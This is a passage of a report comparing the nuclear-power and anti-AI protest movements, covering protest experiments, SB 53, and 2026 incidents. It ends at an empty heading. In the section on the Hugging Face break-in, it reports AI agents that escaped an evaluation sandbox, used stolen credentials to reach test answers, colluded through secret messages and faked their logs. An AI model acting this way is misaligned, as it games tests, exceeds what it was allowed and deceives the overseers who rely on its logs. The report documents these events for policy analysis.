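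Nuclear disasters also do damage that death rates don't measure. In 1991 Belarus spent 22 percent of its national budget on the consequences of Chernobyl. Large areas are still uninhabitable, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts total spending on clean-up and compensation at nearly a trillion dollars.

The cost of the German closures shows how likely or how damaging a nuclear disaster would have to be to justify them. If a disaster costs a trillion euros, closing eight reactors at a cost of three to eight billion euros a year pays for itself if it removes a 0.3 to 0.8 percent annual chance of a disaster. That is between one in 2,700 and one in 1,000 per reactor per year. The historical rate is lower, at about one disaster per 10,000 reactor-years, since the world's reactors have had two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 20,000 reactor-years.

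On that record, the closures were worthwhile only to someone who considers a nuclear disaster four to ten times as bad as its cost in money. That view isn't absurd. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that people dread nuclear accidents because they seem uncontrollable and catastrophic and may harm future generations. Losing a whole region is also arguably worse than the same losses scattered across a continent. But German reactors were safer than the one at Chernobyl. If their chance of a disaster was one in 100,000 per year, at the high end of the engineering estimates Csereklyei cites, a disaster would have to be about 40 to 100 times as bad as its cost in money to justify the closures.

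## Protest experiments, company data and comparisons with other technologies

Researchers can describe a protest to a few thousand people, vary how the protesters behave, and compare the reactions. They can't test whether the Seabrook nuclear plant would have turned out differently if the protesters there in the 1970s had been more polite. The experiments measure opinion, not safety, but they are relevant because the campaigns against nuclear power and AI both depend partly on public support.

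### How people react to extreme protest

*The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments on "extreme protest", meaning actions that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to the Spanish-language site Psyciencia. People who read about activists blocking highways or vandalising property supported the movement less than people who read about milder protests. In five of the six experiments, they also supported its central cause less.

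Even people who shared the activists' politics reacted this way. *The Activist's Dilemma*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that conservatives turned against anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals turned against protesters who blocked cars on their way to a Trump campaign event. Participants thought the extreme actions were immoral, so they felt less connected to the activists and identified with them less.

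The dilemma is that the same actions can attract attention and put pressure on institutions. Activists may not realise they face this dilemma. The researchers also surveyed 121 activists, and all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, which they believed would increase public support.

An unpopular group might still help the rest of its movement through the radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants first read about a group whose goals and tactics the researchers varied. In some versions the group marched peacefully, while in others its members poured blood and entrails over meat trucks or threw stones at the cars of fossil fuel employees. Everyone then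 read the same description of a second, moderate group.

The moderate group had more support when the other group used extreme tactics. Its average support was 5.25 rather than 5.01 in the animal rights experiment and 73.2 rather than 69.3, on a longer scale, in the climate experiment. Both differences are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the one who had read about extreme tactics would support the moderate group more strongly about 54 percent of the time. The animal rights group that used extreme tactics lost 0.95 points of support, four times as much as the moderate group gained.

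Radical goals didn't have the same effect as radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the first group lost support when it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year instead of phasing it out over 15 years, but the moderate group didn't gain any. If this carries over to AI, a peaceful group that wants to stop AI development completely may become less popular without making other groups look more reasonable.

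Simpson and colleagues warn that their method may favour a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one right after the other and could easily compare them. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a larger experiment, found no such effect. Researchers showed each person in a representative sample of 8,001 French people one of four protests, ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure, or none. The extreme protests reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme protests caused larger drops, and a more moderate group did not benefit.

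In Britain, support for the environmental group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The study measured responses to a real campaign rather than an online experiment, but the researchers could not keep a comparison group from hearing about the campaign, so something else may have caused the rise.

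Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more studies, of 178 and 511 people, in which extreme protest reduced support for the activists but not for climate action. In the second study, extreme protest made people more concerned about climate change than moderate protest did.

Extreme protest fairly reliably makes the protesters less popular. It is less clear whether it also damages their cause, partly because researchers asked different questions. For example, someone who sees a blockade can worry more about climate change afterward and still support a carbon tax less.

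### From public opinion to safety

A protest that wins people over makes a technology safer only if those people put pressure on a politician or a company, the politician or company then changes a rule or a practice, and the change reduces a real danger. An experiment that ends with a questionnaire tests only the start of this process.

In the nuclear cases, a movement's popularity had little to do with whether it improved safety. A small group got thousands of pipe supports rebuilt at Comanche Peak without broad public support. Germany's popular movement helped to close working reactors, and air pollution got worse. Unpopular protests might also improve safety in a way none of the experiments could detect, by frightening executives into checking on one another, as the prospect of public anger may have done after Three Mile Island.

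Experiments on AI campaigning are at an early stage. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* is a funding proposal for testing messages about the danger. The earlier experiments dealt with climate change and meat-eating, which were already familiar issues to most participants. People may have weaker opinions about an AI catastrophe, so a protest could move them further in either direction.

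### How organisations respond when people challenge their AI

Some evidence already exists about what companies and public bodies do under pressure. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made specific demands of an organisation that built, used or oversaw an AI system. The cases came from earlier research, news reports and a database of AI incidents.

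The organisations usually resisted. When a customer complained that Air Canada's chatbot had given misleading information, the airline claimed the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Idaho's state government said the formula it used to set Medicaid care budgets was a trade secret. The driverless car company Cruise left key details out of its report to California regulators after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Like the AEC after its cooling tests, Cruise did not disclose the most damaging facts until outsiders started asking.

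Four disputes ended within a year. They were over Stanford University's algorithm for allocating Covid vaccines, an algorithm that set British students' exam grades, and two chatbots. In each case, the harm was immediate, people could clearly see who was responsible, and the organisation had an alternative that was easy to adopt. The British government, for example, went back to grades that teachers had given. This fits Baron and Diermeier's theory that a target gives in when the change would harm it less than the campaign would.

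By contrast, publicity and broad coalitions weren't enough to stop facial recognition in São Paulo's metro or Google's Project Nimbus contract with the Israeli government, or to make AI developers pause, as an open letter had asked. Pi and colleagues point out that the harms in these cases were mostly still to come, and that the demands threatened something the target cared about deeply. Both are true of almost any campaign to prevent an AI catastrophe by stopping AI companies' main work.

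Companies can also protect themselves against protests in advance. Protests by Google's employees ended its work on Project Maven, a US military contract. Its later Nimbus contract doesn't allow it to withdraw its services, so employees who protested against that contract were asking for something Google had already agreed not to do. Whether or not Google accepted this term because of Maven, other companies could accept similar terms to guard against protests.

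The result often depended on whether opponents had legal power. Authors who sued the AI company Anthropic for copyright infringement won compensation and the destruction of pirated datasets, because American law gave them a way to enforce their claim. Several European authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, for misusing personal data, but it has largely avoided paying because it has no offices or assets in Europe. Even after a successful lawsuit, change can take years. A 2017 settlement required Idaho to replace its budget formula, and the state still hadn't finished in 2026.

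Character.AI comes closest to an example of outsiders making a product safer. After media and regulatory pressure, it stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, before any of the lawsuits over harm to teenagers had ended. Many of the other victories won compensation or got rid of a system, but getting rid of a system doesn't always last, because a similar one can appear somewhere else.

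The 43 cases can't show how often pressure works, because Pi and colleagues chose well-documented disputes, and campaigns that fail quietly rarely get news coverage. Most of the cases also involve narrow systems that had already hurt someone. The cases are better evidence about what makes a company give in than about how a campaign affects the most dangerous AI.

### Campaigns that stopped a technology

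Some people think campaigns to stop AI are bound to fail because powerful technologies always spread. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, makes this argument in his book *The Coming Wave*, using general-purpose technologies such as the printing press. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, objects that lone inventors developed many of those, whereas big companies and rival governments are behind AI. Harrison therefore looked at technologies with similar backers or similar dangers, and estimated how many percentage points protest added to the chance of each outcome:

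| Outcome | Added by protest |
|---|---|
| Harvard researchers cancel a test of equipment for cooling the planet | 30–60 |
| British researchers cancel a similar experiment | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| President Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| The superpowers sign arms treaties afterwards | 5–15 |
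| Britain adopts stronger climate policies in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Countries ban ozone-destroying chemicals (CFCs) in the 1970s | 5–25 |
| Countries strengthen the CFC treaty from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Europe stops approving genetically modified crops | 30–50 |

These are rough guesses. Harrison spent two to four hours on each case, was unsure how influential the protests were, and had taken part in AI protests. The original version also used a flawed measure that treated the outcome as certain once people had protested. If an outcome has a 40 percent chance without protest and 60 percent with it, protest adds 20 percentage points, but the original formula would give 60. Harrison changed the definition after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out the flaw in the comments.

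Choosing cases in which people restrained a technology also leaves out the failures. The list suggests that protest sometimes helps, but it can't show whether it helps in half of cases or one in fifty.

Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, argued that none of these campaigns had faced companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments considered so important for competition. Samin thought AI was more like railways. Harrison replied that extending the lives of German reactors would have brought energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit, and the government still reversed its decision to extend them. This is a good answer about money but a weaker one about competition, because closing the reactors didn't risk giving another country the lead in a decisive technology.

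Harrison also considered only whether protests worked, not whether their goals were good. Germany's nuclear phase-out therefore counts as a success, although AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cites an estimate that closing half the country's reactors caused about 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which somebody gave up a valuable technology because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. It uses nuclear power to show that technological development isn't inevitable. It also estimates what the United States gave up. Suppose looser rules made reactors cheaper to build, and the country used them to replace coal for a fifth of its electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year. If nuclear power then cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, the country would save $16 billion and about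 20,000 lives a year. Replacing gas instead would save hardly any money and about 2,000 lives a year.

The $20 figure depends on a regulatory reform bringing American construction costs much closer to South Korea's, which is optimistic given how much of the cost came from poor management and low productivity. AI Impacts also couldn't tell whether activists had deliberately used regulation to slow nuclear power or the NRC had no incentive to get reactors built.

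A technology that one country refuses can also thrive elsewhere. Italy closed its reactors but imports nuclear electricity from its neighbours. European farmers plant about 100,000 hectares of genetically modified crops, while American farmers plant more than 70 million. *Go Mobilize*, Harrison's longer study of the European crop protests, examines whether AI campaigners could achieve a pause led by the United States within five years. If that pause worked like Europe's pause on genetically modified crops, AI development would stop in some countries and continue in others.

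### The nuclear freeze as a model

Many AI campaigners now look to the nuclear freeze movement, which tried to stop the United States and the Soviet Union at the same time. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) describes how activists put the idea on the ballot in three Massachusetts districts that Ronald Reagan carried that year, where it won 59 percent of the vote. Later votes on the freeze covered about a third of the American electorate. In June 1982 around a million people marched to Central Park in New York to support it.

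Lovely admires how simple the demand was. Forsberg thought most people avoided campaigns about single weapons because they involved technical arguments, while anyone could understand a demand to stop. The movement brought together Catholic bishops, retired admirals, trade unions and people who wanted a balanced budget. Opponents of a reactor, however, often had to argue technical questions such as cladding temperatures before a licensing board.

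AI campaigners can also use the freeze to answer the question about foreign rivals, which opponents of power plants never had to address. If someone says that China will build dangerous AI if America doesn't, campaigners can reply that both would have to stop. The movement against nuclear power is also an awkward model for AI campaigners who think it was wrong. One of Harrison's readers, Geoffrey Miller, supports a pause in AI development and more or less supports nuclear power. He suggested copying successful strategies even from movements with misguided goals.

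The sociologist Meyer concludes that movements against nuclear weapons worked "sometimes, somewhat, for a while". The freeze movement did not achieve a freeze. According to Meyer's *How to Save the World*, military spending kept rising and NATO put new nuclear weapons in Europe as the movement declined. But Reagan's officials had talked about being able to "prevail" in a nuclear war, and under pressure from the movement he declared such a war unwinnable. His government also returned to arms control, which Meyer thinks helped the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev continue his reforms.

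Researchers have to infer some of the movement's influence, because politicians rarely admit that protesters changed their minds. Meyer looks for changes in weapons, spending, treaties and speeches that are hard to explain without the movement. The method is sensible, but other explanations are always possible, especially for an event as large as the end of the Cold War.

Meyer also shows how a partial victory can weaken a movement. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 followed an international campaign against nuclear testing. Governments stopped testing in the atmosphere, which was a gain for public health, but they then carried out more tests than before. Once people saw that somebody was managing the problem, fewer protested, and the arms race became easier to continue. A modest AI law could weaken opposition to AI in the same way.

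In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, the conservative writer Rothman (2026) mocks campaigners for taking the freeze as their model. He calls them the most dogmatic opponents of AI and quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". This is more insult than argument, but there are practical reasons to doubt the comparison. Two governments owned nearly all the nuclear weapons, they could count many of each other's missiles by satellite, and nobody sold the weapons to the public. An AI freeze would have to bind private companies in several countries, whose customers want the product and whose work is much harder to see from outside.

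A freeze that everyone obeyed would prevent displacement, but it would make AI safer only if people used the time to do safety research or build the institutions that would check the next systems.

### Differences between reactors and AI

Some lessons from nuclear power should still apply. Employees of an AI company, like the engineers at Comanche Peak, are likely to know about a fault before anyone outside does, and they need somewhere to take it. Other lessons depend on features of reactors that AI doesn't share:

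| | Nuclear reactors | AI | What this changes for opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sites | A plant stays in one place for decades | Data centres are fixed, but a model can run in any suitable one | Neighbours can block a building more easily than a model |
| Ease of copying | Each new reactor takes years and billions of dollars | Anyone who has a model's files can copy them quickly | Nobody can reliably recall a model after its developer publishes the files |
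| Speed of change | A project took about 7 to 12 years in the 1970s | Leading developers release new models every few months | A hearing as long as those for reactors could outlast the model it was about |
| Existing regulator | The NRC must license every commercial reactor | No US agency has to license a model before its release | Campaigners need to win basic oversight before they can demand that it be strict |
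| Visible accidents | People can trace a meltdown to one plant | Many harms are spread thinly, and several companies may share the blame | Opponents may find it harder to prove harm before a disaster |
| Foreign rivals | Closing a reactor rarely hands its customers to a foreign one | Foreign developers can serve the same users and may catch up | Restrictions in one country are more likely to move the work elsewhere |

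## What AI opponents have won so far

American law gives opponents of AI no equivalent to the reactor licensing hearing. They have instead relied on marches, lobbying, lawsuits and local ballots, and they don't all want the same thing.

### Four aims

| Aim | Who pursues it | Main tactics |
|---|---|---|
| A halt to AI development, or a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) | PauseAI, Stop AI, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute | Marches, hunger strikes, open letters, lobbying |
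| Binding safety law | Encode, Secure AI Project | Helping legislators write bills |
| Protection of jobs and creative work | Unions, artists, writers | Strikes, contracts, copyright suits |
| Limits on data centres | Residents, environmental groups | Planning disputes, local ballots |

The groups that want a halt use different methods. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, while Stop AI has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. ControlAI mostly lobbies legislators. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that asked AI developers to pause, and it also grades companies on safety.

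Protests against AI began very small. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, said that people who truly understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a handful of activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought companies could easily ignore a one-day protest. He then organised Stop the AI Race, a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its organisers wanted each chief executive to promise to pause if all the others did. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

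The protests grew after AI models broke into other companies' computers over the summer. In August, climate activists and leaders of unions and civil rights groups launched an organisation called Irreplaceable, which held walkouts in 50 American cities on 20 October to demand a freeze on AI development. Only about two dozen people turned up at OpenAI's office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November, and hundreds marched through London with the climate group Extinction Rebellion on 5 December (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). The nuclear freeze march of 1982, which Irreplaceable takes as its model, was about a thousand times larger than PauseAI's rally.

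Different kinds of opponents have started to work together. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists a nurses' union, the Sunrise Movement (a climate group) and Stop the AI Race among its partners. Some protesters outside OpenAI carried signs about data centres' water use. Opponents of data centres have had the most success at the ballot box, winning nearly all of about 40 local votes in November 2026, though a vote against a data centre doesn't change how anyone trains or tests a model.

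A few people have threatened or used violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because an activist had reportedly made a threat. He was said to be a senior member of Stop AI, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack", but many people on social media cheered the attack. Those commenters aren't a representative sample, and the protest experiments suggest that violence would reduce support for the movement.

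### The laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first American law on the safety of the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. As the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and respect new protections for whistleblowers. They must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risk they find in models they use internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

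That last duty matters because a model can be dangerous before its release. But SB 53 doesn't set a standard that a model must meet, so a developer could comply by accurately describing a poor safety plan. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with risks that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 came from expert lobbying rather than street protest. The California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as its sponsors: Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried to pass a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. Eight of California's members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and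 Governor Newsom vetoed it.

Wiener's sponsors couldn't get the audits into law with the second bill either. An earlier draft of SB 53 still required an annual audit of whether each developer was following its own safety rules, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law doesn't. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, says lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill.

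New York's RAISE Act, written by Assemblyman Alex Bores, had a similar history. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that made it more like California's law. The act requires developers to publish a safety framework and report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so any influence so far has come from companies preparing for it. Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

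There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later. The nuclear industry faced new rules halfway through construction, so this caution is easy to understand. But starting with disclosure only works if companies have to report the events that legislators most need to know about, and in its first year SB 53 did not make them do so.

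Without the sponsors, California probably wouldn't have had an AI safety law in 2025. The law had a smaller effect on what companies did, because several were already publishing frameworks.

### Promises that companies write for themselves

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. In a framework, a company typically lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the protections it will add if a model has them. The idea came from safety researchers inside the companies and at nearby research groups. Unlike a disclosure rule, a framework can directly change how a company tests and releases a model, if the company follows it.

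SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks and bars them from making misleading statements about whether they do. It also gave outsiders a way to complain if a company doesn't comply. In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. Fortune (2026) reports that the model had reached OpenAI's "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity. At that threshold, OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said the company didn't appear to have put them in place.

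This is an accusation, not a ruling, but it's the closest thing in AI to UCS's everyday work. A small group can do this kind of work without a mass movement. But UCS wanted the NRC to enforce rules that the NRC had written, while OpenAI wrote its own rules and can change them.

The Future of Life Institute's safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development if a model came close to certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Competition is one likely reason. SB 53 may be another, because companies that can get into legal trouble for breaking a promise have a reason to promise less. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi had a similar motive for resisting stricter standards.

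### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking ability, with the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers switched off. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated set of machines whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software. They found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke into its servers with stolen credentials.

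The models helped one another. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes a report by METR, a nonprofit research group, on the attack. The models ran as many separate agents, programs that act on their own. These agents left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out several days after the attack that its models were responsible, and said so on 21 July. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed cases in which their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May.

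A victim found the problem without any help from campaigners. Campaigners can't take much credit for the announcement either, since Hugging Face had already made the attack public. It's harder to say what OpenAI would have done if its models had broken into a company that didn't notice. KQED points out that nobody outside the industry knows how often such incidents happen at developers that choose not to disclose them.

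SB 53 didn't require the disclosure. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the state's emergency office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law excludes incidents that happen during a safety evaluation, as this one did. That gap is odd because developers use evaluations to find out what a dangerous model can do. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

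Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is defending his own bill, but he is probably right that a law that required reports in more circumstances would have been more likely to cover it. Even so, the bill might not have prevented the attack. An annual auditor might have criticised OpenAI for running hacking tests so close to the internet, but could easily have missed a software flaw that nobody knew about.

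OpenAI did let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to look into how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. This was far from Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, since OpenAI decided what the two groups could see and, in this case, no regulator had a fuller view.

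Even limited disclosure can make other companies safer. A developer that has read about the attack on Hugging Face can check its own sandbox for the same weakness, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island never got the warning from Davis-Besse that might have prevented their accident.

OpenAI itself said it needed better protections during evaluations and closer monitoring of internal tests. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, it also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed. OpenAI went beyond statements on 28 September, when it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did badly in safety tests.

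That decision is the clearest case so far of a safety concern keeping a finished model from the public. OpenAI's own tests were the immediate reason, but by then California's attorney general was investigating the company, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for slower development. OpenAI might have stopped the release even without this pressure, but nobody outside the company can know.

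The attack also revived the ideas that California had dropped. On 18 November Newsom's administration recommended mandatory safety standards, independent testing from training to release, and a power for the state to order an emergency shutdown. None of this is law yet. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent incidents as a reason for the proposals. As with Three Mile Island, an accident led officials to consider measures that critics had asked for years earlier. The critics' work still helped, because officials in Sacramento were already familiar with audits and shutdown powers when the accident came.

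### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the inquiry started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios first reported in *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). The agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

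There is no sign that protesters prompted the FTC's inquiry. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies that warn about AI of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would shut out smaller competitors. The inquiry would therefore have happened without the protests and, given its timing, without OpenAI's disclosure. The disclosures probably gave the FTC more to ask about.

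The FTC may have learned from the inquiry, but so far the inquiry hasn't visibly changed how anyone builds, tests or releases a model. It could eventually do more, because the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that publishes a safety promise and then ignores it may be deceiving its customers. If the agency took that view, a complaint like the Midas Project's could have consequences well beyond California.

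Other officials are asking courts for more immediate changes. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general requested a temporary injunction against OpenAI, alleging inadequate safety measures. The request cited an Axios report that AI companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents. On 29 September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. These cases are more like the nuclear litigation than marches are, because a judge can order a company to act.

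### Warnings from employees

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. A hundred million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He told Madison Mills of Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (*Scoop*, 2026). Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

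Within a week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model. Coxon had reached more people in a few days than all the marches had, but he can't take all the credit for the executives' statements or the delay. Both chief executives had warned about AI for years, and the summer's incidents had given them new reasons to worry.

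Protesters then used what the insiders had said. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes an emergency protest that PauseAI volunteers organised after Coxon resigned. Irreplaceable put quotations from Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei and Altman on its website. But Coxon had only social media and the press, whereas the engineers at Comanche Peak could testify before a board with the power to withhold a licence.

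Employees who want to report a danger without resigning have limited protection. SB 53's safeguards mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group. The law might not cover an engineer who notices a problem while working on something else.

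LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that California's protections leave out contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to look for dangerous behaviour in models. New York's protections cover more people. Better protection would be fairly easy to introduce, and the experience at Comanche Peak suggests it would be valuable.

### Mass movement or inside game

Most of the gains so far have come from experts, employees and accidents. Some campaigners see this as a reason to keep working quietly, while others see it as evidence that working quietly doesn't achieve enough.

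People who prefer to influence AI from inside governments and companies can point to several policies. President Biden's 2023 executive order included transparency rules for AI, the British government set up an institute that tests new models, and the European Union's AI Act requires some testing and disclosure. Safety researchers inside companies have also won computing power. But President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

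Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, thinks experts will keep losing unless voters back them. McCoy argues that Congress will pass laws on AI and that organised groups will shape them. Safety advocates can't match the industry's money. One network of pro-AI political committees, Leading the Future, has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy therefore wants an alliance with people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres.

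John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, thinks campaigners should start with people's everyday worries about AI and bring up extinction later. As an example, he imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the local school, and one of the children wants to leave college to work in construction.

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, expects that a mass movement against AI would never get to catastrophic risk. He thinks safety advocates have two main assets, expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. Popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centres, may also do little to reduce catastrophic risk. In a 2025 poll, extinction came last among people's worries about AI, which suggests both that advocates need allies and that those allies would have other priorities.

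Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, worries that people who understand the subject poorly would take over the alliance, and cites the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. Others fear that AI will become a partisan issue, as climate change did in the United States. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US wants a large movement but says it must avoid this "at all costs".

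The experts could also lose their access to companies and governments because of the movement's hardliners. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted his words. Access is worth protecting, since METR could not have studied the agents' messages without it. But it also gives companies influence over their critics, as the limits on METR's investigation show. De Simone thinks some safety advocates are too ready to see certain AI companies as the good guys.

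The history of SB 53 supports McCoy on one point. Expert groups got a disclosure law, but they twice failed to overcome the industry's opposition to mandatory audits. A large movement might have made it harder for politicians to drop the audits, but it might also have demanded something else. The idea of mandatory audits was revived in 2026 after a break-in rather than a public protest.

The nuclear record suggests that broad public pressure and small expert groups suit different jobs. A small, well-informed group could succeed at Comanche Peak because a licensing board already existed. Creating one for AI would mean defeating some very rich companies in a legislature, and it's hard to see how experts could do that without either broad public support or another serious accident. Once the board existed, it would need people who understood the models well enough to ask the right questions.

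Building public support also takes time. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade, which changed many people's minds quickly. But Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807, twenty years after the campaign's organisers formed their committee, and many of the people now marching against AI don't think they have that long.

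## Whether AI rules are becoming a growing compliance burden

If campaigners win binding rules on AI, regulators could keep adding to them and seldom cut them back, as they did with nuclear rules. AI rules would be following the same pattern if duties accumulated, governments rarely removed any, new duties applied to systems that companies were already building, and complying cost more than the reduction in risk was worth. So far duties are accumulating, but governments have also removed or postponed many.

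### New duties

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI since September 2025. El Español's *El AI Act entra en una nueva fase* (2026) reports that a new set of duties under the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. They include telling people when they are dealing with an AI.

The American government is also adding requirements for AI developers without passing new laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. California legislators had twice failed to make audits compulsory. News From The States (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, reports that California and dozens of countries now want mandatory audits.

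The number of laws overstates the compliance burden, because their requirements are largely the same. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should have to write and publish safety frameworks, and a company can use most of one framework in every state. The company still has to track differences, such as New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

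AI companies have faced few backfits so far. If a legislature demands a new test or report while a company is training a model, the company can usually comply after training ends. A rule about how to train the model would be much more disruptive, because the company might have to start over. The American state laws let developers decide how to train their models.

### What compliance costs

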